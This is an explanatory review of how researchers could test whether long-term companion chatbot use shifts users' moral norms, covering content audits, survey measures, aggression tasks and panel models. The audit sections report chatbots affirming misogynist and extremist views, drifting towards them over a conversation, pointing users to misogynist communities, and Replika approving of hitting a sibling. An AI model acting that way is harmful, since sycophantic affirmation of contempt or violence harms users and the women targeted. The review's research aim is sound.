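# What evidence could show that long-term chatbot use shifts users' moral norms

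## The claim, and what would have to be true

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. The term covers chatbots sold for that purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, as well as general assistants such as ChatGPT, which many people use in the same way. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 52 per cent of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month.

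Conversations with a chatbot can go on for months, and the chatbot often goes along with whatever the user proposes. Campaigners, researchers and lawmakers have therefore begun to ask what such use does to people's moral norms. The term covers both personal moral judgements (what someone thinks is right or wrong) and perceived norms (what someone thinks other people do or approve of), and one can change without the other. A man may still think it wrong to read his girlfriend's messages but come to believe that most men do it. Critics fear normalisation, in which conduct that once seemed wrong comes to seem acceptable or common.

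### Two versions of the claim

*Invisible No More*, by the British research team of McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest statement of the claim. It describes four ways in which chatbots contribute to violence against women and girls. A chatbot may start the abuse, for instance by sending unsolicited sexual messages; help a user stalk or harass someone; act out rape, incest or child abuse with the user in role-play; or make abuse seem ordinary by agreeing with contempt for women or leaving it unchallenged. The role-play, they write, can "desensitise users, and rehearse abuse against women and girls". As an example of agreement, they quote Replika answering "they absolutely are" to "women are bitches". In their account, repetition and humour gradually weaken people's condemnation of abuse, so that it alarms them less.

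The claim describes a risk, mostly using "can" and "may", and places the harm of normalisation mainly in the surrounding culture and less in any one user. This focus on culture makes the claim harder to test, since a study of individual users could miss a change that spreads through everybody.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, make a narrower claim, about manners. Someone who talks to a compliant machine learns that a terse command works as well as a courteous request, and that a rude remark has no consequences. Gu and colleagues propose that people carry these habits into their dealings with other people, which they call norm leakage. For thirty years researchers had mostly studied the reverse, how people bring human manners to their computers. The new hypothesis draws on research on behavioural spillover, which has found,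 for example, that people who recycle at work are more likely to recycle at home. Gu and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger with sycophantic AI, meaning systems that affirm the user's views and actions more than is warranted. They cite experiments in which a short exchange with an AI changed how people treated others soon afterwards, but say that nobody knows how long such effects last or how large they are in ordinary life.

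The two claims predict different things, so evidence for one is at best weak evidence for the other. A user could become curt with colleagues without thinking any worse of women, and someone who often does violent role-play could stay courteous to everyone.

### The chain of links

Both claims nevertheless have the same skeleton. For either to be true of a given user, all of this has to hold:

1. The chatbot produces or affirms the content at issue, such as contempt for women or meek agreement with a bully.
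2. The user meets that content repeatedly in ordinary use.
3. The user's moral judgement or perceived norm changes (or, for norm leakage, the user's habits and expectations do).
4. The change outlasts the conversation.
5. It reaches the user's dealings with other people.
6. It would not have happened without the chatbot.

Each of the six links can seem likely even when the whole chain is unlikely. If each link has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has a chance of about 26 per cent (0.8⁶). Some harms don't require all six links. A lasting rise in contempt for women would worry many people even if it never changed how anyone behaved. But campaigners who warn of violence are claiming that the whole chain holds, and evidence for the early links is not evidence for the later ones.

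There is particular reason to doubt that repeated contact with a view changes people's judgement, because people constantly meet views they go on rejecting. Whether any change lasts is a separate question. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports evidence on both points, but from short conversations rather than months of companionship.

The claim is causal because it requires that the change would not have happened otherwise. Knox and colleagues define harm in a similar way, saying that a companion harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. Researchers can test the first comparison by studying people with and without a chatbot, but the second requires comparing users of two chatbots, perhaps one that agrees with contempt for women and one that challenges it. A product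 could be harmful by the second comparison but not the first if its users ended up no worse than non-users while users of the better design improved. Knox and colleagues present their causal pathways as hypotheses for others to test.

### Rival explanations, and the opposite possibility

Suppose a survey finds that heavy users of companion chatbots hold more hostile views of women than non-users do. This could happen in at least three ways even if the chatbots had no effect.

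One is selection, meaning that users already differed from non-users before they began using chatbots. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, notes that young men are over-represented both among frequent users of AI companions and among people vulnerable to worldviews built on grievance. That overlap alone could produce the survey result. Selection also occurs among users of a single product. McGlynn and colleagues found that Chub AI, a role-play platform, offers "rape" and "domestic abuse" among its character labels. A user who picks such a label had some interest in it before the first message.

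Wider cultural change could also shift users' moral norms over time. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Women in an artificially enhanced information space* (2026) describes a global backlash against gender equality and women's rights. If attitudes are hardening across the population, researchers who follow chatbot users for two years will see the same change in them.

Other media could also shift users' norms, since people who use chatbots also watch pornography, follow influencers and argue on social platforms. McGlynn and colleagues themselves point out that mainstream pornography sites carry non-consensual material and have very large audiences. For norm leakage, the obvious rival explanation is messaging apps, which, as Gu and colleagues concede, already reward people for being brief and blunt.

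Chatbots might also improve norms. Gu and colleagues allow that some users may practise patience or empathy with an AI, and that a system which models politeness could offset the effect they fear. Among the companion users in *Large Language Lovers* (2026), one left a religion and another reported a better marriage. Some observers would see leaving a religion as a loss and others as a liberation, so researchers have to say before they start which changes they will count as harm. They also have to look beyond the average, which would stay the same if a chatbot made some users kinder and others more contemptuous in equal measure.

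### What content audits establish

Most of the direct evidence so far comes from content audits, in which researchers collect or provoke a chatbot's replies and then classify them.

Dukić and colleagues tested ten chatbots, three of them companions, on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Two analysts played users who were curious about extreme ideas, already convinced of them, or thinking of acting on them. They opened with scripted messages and then improvised. Each conversation stopped at ten messages. The analysts sorted the chatbots' replies, about 1,800 in total, by type and scored them for risk from 1 (none) to 5 (critical).

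Arya, a chatbot from the fringe platform Gab, was an outlier, with 162 of its 180 replies scoring 4 or more. When the other nine chatbots received misogynist messages, they pushed back in 49 per cent of replies and offered counter-arguments without taking a firm stand in another 21 per cent. They affirmed the user's framing without challenge in 19.5 per cent and encouraged or escalated it in 1.7 per cent. Some of the worst replies steered the user towards misogynist influencers and online communities. Mainstream products therefore affirm contempt for women in a meaningful share of replies, though they resist it more often.

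How often a chatbot affirmed the user uncritically depended on the type of product. Across all three topics, the companions Nomi and Replika did so in 49 and 42 per cent of replies, Character.AI in 21 per cent, and ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok in between 3 and 7 per cent. On misogyny alone, average risk was only slightly higher for companions (1.9) than for general assistants (1.7). The analysts had also set up their companions to be "edgy" and "judgement-free", which may have encouraged some of the agreement. Excluding Arya, average risk rose from 1.6 at the first message to 2.1 at the tenth. Nomi sometimes rejected an extremist narrative early on and had adopted it by the end. Claude showed no rise and regularly talked the supposed user down. Ten messages cannot show whether replies keep drifting like this over hundreds, but if they do, short tests understate the risk in the replies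 that long-term users receive.

In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed 35,390 excerpts of conversations with Replika that 10,149 users had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. They classed 29.3 per cent as containing harmful behaviour by the chatbot. In one, a user asked whether it was all right to hit a brother with a belt, and Replika said it was fine. Harassment and violence made up about a third of the harmful cases. Biased opinions, the category closest to contempt for a group, made up 3 per cent of the harmful cases, or less than 1 per cent of all excerpts.

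The 29.3 per cent is the share of posted excerpts labelled harmful, not the rate of harm across all Replika conversations, and people are most likely to post exchanges that shock them. The researchers classified 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts by hand and found harm in 454, or 22.7 per cent; a language model then labelled the rest. The gap between 22.7 and 29.3 is too large to be due to chance in a sample of that size, so the model probably labelled excerpts harmful more readily than the researchers did.

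The excerpts also preserve some of the users' reactions, and many of the reactions that Zhang and colleagues quote are protests. "They need to be taught about consent," wrote one person about Replika's sexual advances. Someone who posts a screenshot in outrage has met the content without coming to accept it, and may even hold the norm more firmly afterwards. (Users who had stopped noticing would have had less reason to post, so the protests prove little about the rest.)

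Together, the two studies leave no serious doubt that chatbots produce and affirm such content. Zhang and colleagues also show that some real users encountered it, but not how often a typical user does. Neither study provides evidence about the later steps in the chain. The ISD study had no users whose views could change, and Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that data linking extremist conversations to real-world action are limited. Zhang and colleagues say the direct consequences for users are outside the scope of their work. Dukić and colleagues write that repeated interactions normalise harmful narratives, but this is their interpretation of the chatbots' replies, since they did not measure anyone's norms.

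The wider literature is limited. McGlynn and colleagues searched for research on chatbots and violence against women and girls, found 2,345 possible studies, and kept 12 academic ones along with four policy reports. Five of the 12 had passed peer review, six covered only Replika, and nine used data from 2023 or earlier, which is old for this technology. McGlynn and colleagues conclude that the field fails to recognise such violence as a harm at all. However, they searched for research on what chatbots do, using keywords that included "misogyny" and "harassment" but no term for attitudes or norms. The 12 studies therefore can't be counted as tests of normalisation, and their small number is not evidence for or against the claim.

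### Some terms of measurement

Testing the later links requires human participants and numerical measurements, and an invented example can introduce most of the vocabulary. In this example, researchers recruit 200 adults and randomly assign 100 of them to talk to a companion chatbot every day for a month, while the other 100 don't use one. Afterwards, all 200 rate how acceptable it is to monitor a partner's phone, from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

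The hundred people without a chatbot are the control group, with whom researchers compare the treated group. They show what would have happened to the treated group without chatbots, including any effect of cultural change. Assigning people by lot is called randomisation, and a study that does this is a randomised trial. Because nobody chooses their group, lonely people, young men and people already hostile to women end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. Selection therefore cannot explain a difference between the groups that is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

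Say the chatbot group averages 43 and the control group 40. Whether three points is a lot depends on how much people differ in the first place. The standard deviation (SD) measures that spread. If it is 15, and the scores follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of people lie within 15 points of their group's average. Cohen's d is the difference between the averages counted in standard deviations:

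d = (43 − 40) / 15 = 0.2

At this size the groups overlap almost entirely. The average person in the chatbot group scores higher than about 58 per cent of the control group, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. Gu and colleagues cite an experiment that found an effect of similar size (d = 0.24). People judged a stranger's work more harshly after dealing with a partner they thought was an AI than after dealing with one they thought was human.

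Often researchers cannot assign chatbots to people, so they ask people how much they use chatbots and what they think. They report a correlation, written r, which measures how closely two things go together and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. In the invented trial, the correlation between having the chatbot and the score would be about 0.1, so d = 0.2 and r = 0.1 can describe the same modest difference. A correlation from a survey does not show why two things go together. Chatbot use might lead to hostile views, hostile views might lead to chatbot use, or something else might cause both.

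### The nearest precedent, and where it stops

Fluent companion chatbots are only a few years old, so nobody can yet study a generation that grew up with them. But researchers have spent decades studying whether repeated exposure to some kind of conduct through television, violent video games or social media makes it seem more normal and changes what people do. They faced problems that also apply to research on chatbots. Aggressive children may prefer aggressive games, the whole culture changes while a study is running, and a questionnaire filled in after ten minutes of play is a poor guide to the effects of ten years of it. Their disputes are the best available record of which study designs hold up under criticism.

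Unlike a broadcast, a chatbot answers the user, adapts to them and may remember earlier conversations, and the user helps write the text. McGlynn and colleagues argue that this makes role-play more immersive than ordinary pornography and more likely to blur fantasy and everyday life. Dukić and colleagues stress that the exchange is private, so no one else is present to object. Both arguments suggest stronger effects than television had, but other differences suggest weaker ones. A user who helps write a role-play has good reason to know that it is fiction. A popular television programme also gives viewers some indication of what other people find acceptable, because millions watch it, whereas a private chat gives users none unless they take the chatbot to speak for people in general.

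Chatbot users help write the conversations they read, which also makes their exposure (what they were shown or took part in, and how much of it) harder to measure than that of television viewers. Media researchers could rate the violence in a programme once and know roughly what every viewer had seen. Two people who spend a hundred hours with the same chatbot may see entirely different content, partly because of the attitudes they brought with them. Hours of use are therefore a poor measure of exposure, and researchers need the conversations themselves.

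## How to measure a change in moral norms

Researchers who had a record of every conversation would know only what a user was exposed to. To learn what changed in the user, they would have to measure personal moral judgements, perceived norms and conduct separately.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm by what people expect of one another. For example, a group of young men has a norm against reading a girlfriend's messages if enough of them prefer to leave her phone alone as long as they expect most of the others to do the same and believe most of the others think they should. Bicchieri calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation. Social psychologists make nearly the same distinction, dividing perceived norms into descriptive norms, about what people in a group do, and injunctive norms, about what they approve of (McDonald and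 Crandall, 2015).

Perceived norms and behaviour can change while personal judgements stay the same. In Rwanda after the genocide, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck studied a radio show that featured an interethnic couple. According to the Association for Psychological Science, listeners came to see such relationships as normal and their behaviour seemed to follow, but their personal beliefs did not necessarily change. If Paluck had asked only about beliefs, she might have missed the show's effects.

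In *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change*, Tankard and Paluck argue that people judge what is typical or desirable from a few selected sources, and that their impressions rarely match how those around them behave. Prentice and Paluck compare a perceived norm to a hypothesis that people keep testing against what they see. Some users could treat a chatbot's agreement as more evidence of what the norm is. Someone who spends every evening with a chatbot may also see less of other people, and so take longer to correct a mistaken impression.

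Researchers need to ask people about their beliefs, because behaviour alone doesn't reveal them. Bicchieri and Lindemans note that evaluators of programmes against child marriage have good methods for tracking behaviour, but that their methods for tracking the underlying beliefs and preferences remain problematic. For example, a father may think his daughter is too young to marry but marry her off anyway because the neighbours expect it, and a count of weddings would not distinguish him from a father who favours the practice.

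### Questions about one norm

The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, which the psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske published in 1996, is the obvious starting point for measuring hostility towards women. People rate its 22 statements from 0 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Half of the statements measure hostile sexism, and the other half measure benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection.

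Someone who agrees with the inventory's statement that women exaggerate their problems is expressing a belief about women, not judging any conduct right or wrong. A user's score could rise while he still thought it just as wrong to insult or spy on a woman. Researchers therefore also need to ask users directly how wrong they think such conduct is.

| What the researchers want to know | Sample item |
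|---|---|
| Attitude to women | "Women exaggerate problems they have at work" (0 to 5) |
| Personal moral judgement | How wrong is it for a man to read his girlfriend's messages without asking? (0 to 100) |
| Perceived norm: what others do | Of 100 men your age, how many have done this? |
| Perceived norm: what others approve of | Of 100 men your age, how many would say it is wrong? |
| Conduct | Grade this job application; your grade will help decide who gets the post |

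*A Conceptual Review of Lab-Based Aggression Paradigms* (McCarthy and Elson, 2018) describes a task in which a bad evaluation hurts someone's chances of getting something they want. The last item adapts this task by showing half the participants an application with a woman's name and the other half the same application with a man's name. If chatbot users marked the woman down more than the control group did, they would be treating women worse, whatever they said in the questionnaire.

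The questions about perceived norms have to name a group. A chatbot might change what a user believes about men in general but not what he believes about his own friends, who probably influence his behavior more. Bicchieri's account also requires asking whether his behavior depends on other people, for example whether he would still read the messages if he learned that most of his friends disapproved. If his answer never depends on other people, he is acting on personal conviction or habit, and a change in the perceived norm should not affect what he does.

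### Answers that change by themselves

People's answers to moral questions often change even without a chatbot. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could save five lives by causing one death. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should cause the death, then rated the same dilemmas again about a week later. Forty-nine per cent of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average, and 14 per cent crossed from one side of the scale to the other. More than half of the participants reversed their judgment on at least one dilemma. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66.

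Few of these people seem to have changed their ratings because they were persuaded. Only about 17 per cent of the changed ratings came from participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them. When the researchers asked a third time, ratings that had changed once were more likely than others to change again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong allow that some of the changes may be measurement error, and that people's real judgements may be steadier than their answers.

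Earlier retests of other moral questionnaires gave correlations from 0.44 to 0.82, so inconsistent answers may not be limited to dilemmas about killing. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that answers to dilemmas and to general moral statements were about equally stable. Attitudes to women may be steadier than either, so chatbot researchers should run a retest on their own questions before the main study.

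Without a control group, researchers who had used these dilemmas could have announced that one verdict in seven flipped after a week with a chatbot. (They would also have to reckon with regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme the second time.) A control group deals with this problem, but random movement still makes real effects look smaller. If all the instability is noise, then:

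observed d = true d × √reliability = 0.2 × √0.66 ≈ 0.16

To detect the smaller figure, researchers need about one and a half times as many participants. They can also ask everyone twice at each stage and average the answers. If the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the standard formula gives a reliability of 2 × 0.66 / (1 + 0.66), or about 0.80, up from 0.66. But answering twice requires more patience from participants. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited 461 people and had usable answers from 241 after three short rounds in about two weeks, because some dropped out and others failed attention checks. A study lasting months would have to pay people well to stay.

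The way researchers ask a question can also change which of two acts people judge worse, as Landy, Lemli and colleagues showed in *Moral preference reversals*, across six studies with 719 people. The questions must therefore stay the same in every round, although participants may then remember their earlier answers and repeat them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between rounds to make that less likely.

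### Answers meant to please

A user who has grown more contemptuous of women may not admit it on a questionnaire, and such socially desirable answering would hide a harmful change. Demand effects can instead make a change appear where there is none. Someone asked about women after a month of talking to a sexist chatbot can guess what the researchers expect and may answer accordingly. Both distortions can occur in the same study, and researchers cannot assume that they cancel out.

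A list experiment can reduce socially desirable answering. Participants are randomly split into two groups. Those in the first group read four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. Those in the second do the same with the four statements and a fifth, that women exaggerate their problems at work. Nobody reveals which statements they agree with. If the average counts are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30 per cent of people agree with the fifth statement.

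The list experiment protects privacy but gives a less precise estimate than a direct question. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of one statement, its margin of error is nearly nine percentage points in either direction. Asking all 2,000 people directly would give a margin of about two points. The list experiment would need nearly twenty times as many people to match that precision, and it still would not show which users had changed.

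To measure perceived norms, researchers can use a method that Bicchieri and the economist Erte Xiao developed in 2009. It first asks people what they think is right, then pays them for correctly predicting the others' answers. The payment gives participants a reason to report what they really expect, but it doesn't reward honesty in the first step. Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough point out in *Measuring Norms* (2024) that people may misreport their own beliefs there to look good. Participants who foresee this will predict what others are willing to say, which may be more respectable than what others think.

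Researchers can guard against demand effects by disguising the outcome they are measuring. In the job application, for example, participants think they are helping to fill a post. This deception requires ethical approval and an explanation afterwards, and some participants see through it.

Researchers can also have an apparently unrelated team send participants a general questionnaire weeks after the chatbot study ends, with a few of the relevant questions included. This also tests whether a change has lasted. However, more people drop out, and a null result could mean that the chatbot had no effect or that the effect had faded. Researchers can separate these possibilities by surveying a randomly chosen half of the participants straight away, but this leaves fewer people for the delayed comparison.

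Partners and friends can report conduct that the user would not admit to or has not noticed. But they see only part of the user's life, and a girlfriend who resents the chatbot may blame it for behavior it didn't cause. Users with no partner and few friends, who may be among the heaviest users, would be missing from the data. Asking a woman about her partner's abuse can also put her in danger if he finds out, so researchers need a safe way to reach her and may have to leave out the most serious questions. Hernandez Pena (2026), in *Future Directions in Aggression Research*, suggests other ways around the limits of questionnaires, including short surveys during daily life and analysis of social media posts. Posts record real conduct, but only what people are willing to show in public.

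### When the scale is the problem

Suppose a man strongly agrees that he treats women with respect, both before and after a year of chatbot use, but during that year he stops counting sneers as disrespect. His score stays the same even though his standard has dropped, and that drop is what critics mean by normalisation.

Researchers can look for a change in how people interpret the questions with a test of measurement invariance, which checks whether people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers at both times. They fit a statistical model that links each answer to the attitude, force the links to be equal before and after, and check whether the model now fits the data much worse. The test requires several questions per attitude and usually hundreds of participants. Because it compares the questions with one another, it can miss a change in interpretation that affects all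 of them equally. Asking about specific acts reduces this risk, since "Called a woman a bitch during an argument" leaves less room for reinterpretation than "disrespect", but a list of specific acts will always leave some out.

A scale can also be too coarse to detect small changes. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, an effect of d = 0.2 is 0.3 points, the same average change as if three people in ten moved one point in the same direction and the rest did not move. The problem is worse for serious violence. If nearly everyone marks hitting a partner as "never acceptable", someone who has become slightly less sure will probably still tick that box. A scale from 0 to 100 helps, as do questions about milder conduct on which people disagree. But finer scales also record more random variation, and greater tolerance of snooping on a partner's phone is very different from the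 violence that campaigners fear.

### The dispute over noise blasts

Conduct is even harder to measure. Researchers who study violent media have relied heavily on the competitive reaction time task and have argued over it for years.

Participants believe they are playing a reaction game against a stranger, usually over 25 or 30 rounds. Before each round, they choose how loud a blast of noise the stranger will hear if he loses, and often how long it will last. When they lose, they hear a blast that the stranger supposedly chose. The stranger doesn't exist, and a computer program decides who wins and how loud a blast the participant hears. Researchers treat louder and longer blasts as greater aggression. An earlier version of the task, from 1967, used electric shocks. In the version described in *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression* (Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues,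 2021), the highest settings are 100 decibels and five seconds, and participants can also choose no noise.

Psychologists commonly define aggression as behaviour meant to harm someone who wants to avoid it. McCarthy and Elson accept that a noise blast can meet this definition, but only at the mildest end. They add that participants cannot talk to the opponent, compromise or issue a warning, so a loud blast may be an attempt to deter or to protest. A participant who has just been insulted may also guess that the study is about aggression and play along to get it over with. Retaliation also affects the blasts participants choose. In *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014) analysed three of their own experiments. In two of them, the opponent's previous blast explained roughly a third or more of the variation in participants' next choices.

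#### Does it predict real violence?

Lobbestael and colleagues review the evidence in the task's favour. Scores rise with provocation and alcohol, and people who report more aggression in their lives tend to choose stronger blasts. But this last finding has all the problems of self-report. They also count it as a sign of realism that violent scenes raise scores on the task as they raise real physical aggression, which assumes the answer in a dispute about whether violent media cause real aggression.

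*Neurophysiological Correlates of Laboratory-Induced Aggression in Young Men* (2011) comes closer to real violence by comparing men with and without a violent history. Both groups chose stronger punishments when they believed the opponent would really receive them, which suggests that participants take the punishment seriously. The groups' brain activity differed as they chose, but that is far from showing that the task can predict who will be violent.

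Some researchers have drawn much larger conclusions. Elson and colleagues describe an experiment in which students gave stronger noise blasts after reading a Bible passage where God sanctions violence. The researchers who ran the experiment suggested that extremists who read such passages at length might become more brutal.

#### One set of data, three conclusions

In one of the experiments that Elson and colleagues reanalysed, 84 people played the shooting game Unreal Tournament 3 for twelve minutes. Half fired grenades and saw gory deaths, while the other half fired tennis balls from a toy gun. Everyone then did the noise task. Elson and colleagues scored the results in 13 ways that other researchers had used in published work. Eleven of those scores showed no statistically significant difference between the groups, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more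 than 5 per cent of the time.

One of the two exceptions was the number of very loud blasts (8 to 10 on a ten-point scale), which was clearly higher after the violent game. But people who played the violent game also chose more very quiet blasts (1 to 3), so the average hardly changed. Depending on the score used, the same data could show that the violent game made people more aggressive, less aggressive or neither. In the largest of the three experiments, with 214 participants, none of the 13 scores showed a significant effect.

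Lobbestael and colleagues report a later count by Elson, who found 157 ways of calculating a score in 130 publications. Some differ trivially, for example by averaging 30 rounds instead of 25, but most appear in only one publication, and researchers seldom explain their choice.

#### The defence

Warburton and Bushman reply, in *The competitive reaction time task* (2019), that this flexibility lets researchers test many hypotheses. They have a point, because different blasts can measure different things. The first comes before the opponent has done anything, so it can measure unprovoked aggression, while later ones measure retaliation. But the flexibility is justified only if researchers choose the score for a stated reason before they see the data.

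*Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* (2019), another defense of the task, reports that the task's links with personality traits vary only slightly with the scoring method. That is reassuring for personality research, but it doesn't address the finding by Elson and colleagues that the apparent effect of an experimental treatment can depend on the scoring method.

It is better to use a standard procedure. In *Validating a Standardized Approach to the Taylor Aggression Paradigm*, Chester and Lasko tested a fixed version of the task in two preregistered studies, with 177 and 167 participants. Scores agreed with those from other laboratory tasks and rose when the researchers provoked people. The evidence for a link with aggression outside the laboratory was mixed. Lobbestael and colleagues pooled data from 423 people and found that choices made before the first unpleasant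 noise clustered separately from those made after it, so they recommend averaging the two sets separately.

Researchers still use the task. *Joy and compassion as prosocial antidotes to aggression* (2026) uses the online version by Lobbestael and colleagues. In *Both partners' negative emotion drives aggression during couples' conflict* (2024), real couples sent the blasts to each other face to face and could set only the loudness, as Elson and colleagues had advised. Such changes largely resolve the complaint about scoring, but they do much less to show that a noise blast is a valid stand-in for violence, and the critics still have the stronger argument on that point.

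A chatbot study could easily repeat the problem. If participants write messages to a woman and researchers rate each message for contempt, the researchers could report the average rating, the worst rating, the rating of the first message or the number of insults. They should publish their choice in advance.

### The minimum for a chatbot study

To speak of norms, a study of chatbots and hostility towards women would need at least these outcomes, for both the chatbot group and the control group:

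1. Personal judgements of specific acts, in the same words before and after, with the hostile half of the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory alongside.
2. Perceived norms, with separate questions about what a named group does and what it approves of.
3. At least one measure of conduct towards real people, or people whom participants believe to be real, with a scoring rule fixed in advance.
4. A repeat of the questions some weeks after the chatbot use ends, preferably from a team that participants do not connect with the study.

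Few research teams could afford all of this plus list experiments and reports from partners. A smaller study can still be useful if the researchers describe the result as a change in what they measured. For example, a rise in hostile sexism alone is a change in attitude, and a higher estimate of how many men snoop is a change in a perceived norm.

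## Surveys: did the chatbot change users, or attract them?

*Digital companions* (Arvidsson, 2026) surveyed 401 British men aged 18 to 25 and found that those who treated AI as company tended to hold more hostile views of women than the others did. The survey is student work from Durham University. Most of the men were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They filled in the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory and a 12-statement scale of "relational AI use", which included "I think of my AI as something like a companion or friend". Relational use and hostile sexism correlated at r = 0.44, several times the correlation usually found in research on television or violent games.

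The scale measures how a man relates to AI, not how much he uses it or what its replies contain. A man who installed an app last week could score as high as one who has talked to it every night for two years, so the correlation can't show whether sexism rises with exposure. Some of the correlation may also come from people who tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire.

### Three explanations for one correlation

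Chatbots may have made some of these men more contemptuous, or men who already saw women as adversaries may have preferred a companion that doesn't argue. Or something else, such as a string of rejections or time spent in misogynist forums, may have led the same men to both chatbots and hostility. Arvidsson mostly discusses the second explanation, suggesting that AI offers such men company they can predict and control, but treats the result as an association, not proof of a cause.

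A common cause could explain all of it. Suppose bitterness about dating correlates at 0.66 with relational AI use and at 0.66 with hostile sexism, and that nothing else connects the two. They will then correlate at:

0.66 × 0.66 ≈ 0.44

That would account for the whole Durham result without any effect of chatbots. Few single traits correlate so strongly with anything, but four weaker traits, unrelated to one another and each correlating at 0.33 with both measures, would together produce the same correlation (4 × 0.33 × 0.33 ≈ 0.44).

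Researchers usually respond by measuring the likely common causes and adjusting for them. Arvidsson measured entitlement, the belief that one deserves more than other people, which correlated at 0.35 with relational use. In a regression that also included entitlement and benevolent sexism, the coefficient for hostile sexism was 0.31. This smaller figure isn't necessarily closer to the truth, because if chatbots made men feel entitled and entitlement made them hostile, adjusting for entitlement would remove part of a real effect. Researchers also can't adjust for causes they didn't measure.

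An earlier study is consistent with selection, in which people's existing attitudes attract them to the technology. Connor Leshner and Jessica Johnson asked 223 Canadian undergraduates how they would feel about friendship or sex with a robot. Dolan (2024) reports in *Sexist men show a greater interest in "robosexuality"* that men with more hostile views of women were more interested in sex with a robot. The robots were hypothetical, so using them cannot have caused the hostility. The sample was small, and sex with a robot differs from conversation with a chatbot, but the study shows that hostile men can be drawn to an artificial partner before they have had one. It did not test whether having one would make them more hostile.

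### Asking the same people again

In a panel study, researchers question the same people several times, so they can see whether chatbot use comes before a change in attitude or after it. The traditional analysis is the cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each score in one survey from both scores in the survey before:

hostility₂ = a × hostility₁ + b × use₁ + error

use₂ = c × use₁ + d × hostility₁ + error

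If b is positive, men who used chatbots more became more hostile than their earlier hostility would predict, which looks like an effect of chatbot use. If d is positive, hostile men went on to use chatbots more, which looks like selection.

The model can find both where neither exists, because it mixes stable differences between people with changes within them. Suppose every man has a fixed level of hostility and a fixed level of chatbot use, and his answers only vary at random around them. Hostility and use correlate at 0.44, as in Durham, whether researchers measure them on the same day or months apart. Each score correlates at 0.7 with itself from one survey to the next. The model then gives:

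b = (0.44 − 0.7 × 0.44) / (1 − 0.44²) ≈ 0.16

It gives the same figure for d. Researchers would report that chatbot use makes men more hostile and that hostility in turn leads them to use chatbots, although no man in the example has changed. This happens because a single answer imperfectly measures a man's usual hostility, and his chatbot use provides some further information about it.

The random-intercept version of the model deals with this by giving each person a baseline of his own:

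hostility in a survey = his own average + his deviation that time

It splits chatbot use in the same way and then looks for links only between the deviations. It tests whether a man is more hostile than usual after months in which he used a chatbot more than usual. In the example above, it would correctly find that he is not. The model needs at least three surveys, and it doesn't rule out temporary causes such as a breakup, which could raise both chatbot use and hostility for a while. Also, if a chatbot changed a man before the first survey and he has stayed that way, the model counts the change as part of his baseline. A null result among people who had used companions for years would therefore be weak evidence of safety, so researchers should recruit some people before they start using one.

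The random-intercept model sometimes fails to converge, meaning that the software cannot settle on estimates. This happened in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, which surveyed the same students three times, so the researchers used a version of the older model instead. In that model, support from chatbots was linked to more social anxiety later and, between the second and third surveys, to less loneliness. Stable differences among the students could account for some of both links.

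### A year of chatbots and loneliness

Individual surveys have linked chatbot use to both more and less loneliness. Among the young men Arvidsson surveyed, relational AI use was associated with more loneliness (r = 0.18). But *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found that people who used AI for companionship were less lonely.

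The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed people for 12 months, and their panel is a useful model for a study of norms. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one of four surveys. Each survey asked how often they had used chatbots for social purposes over the past four months, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. Social purposes included companionship, regular conversation and advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26 and 30 per cent of respondents reported some social use.

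People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots four months later. People whose use had increased also tended to report more isolation in the following survey. Folk and Dunn also asked about breakups, house moves and other major events. These did not predict more chatbot use, so they are less likely to have caused both the isolation and the chatbot use.

On a broader measure of how socially connected people felt, those who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that people's sense of connection is part of a stable self-image, which a chatbot would not be expected to change. Hostility towards women is probably closer to this stable self-image than to a passing feeling of isolation. A year-long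 panel on norms could therefore easily detect selection but miss a slow effect of chatbot use.

Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions. They used two measures of loneliness and found a harmful effect on only one, so it matters which they would have named as the main outcome beforehand. A panel survey of moral norms has even more possible outcomes, so its researchers should preregister a main one.

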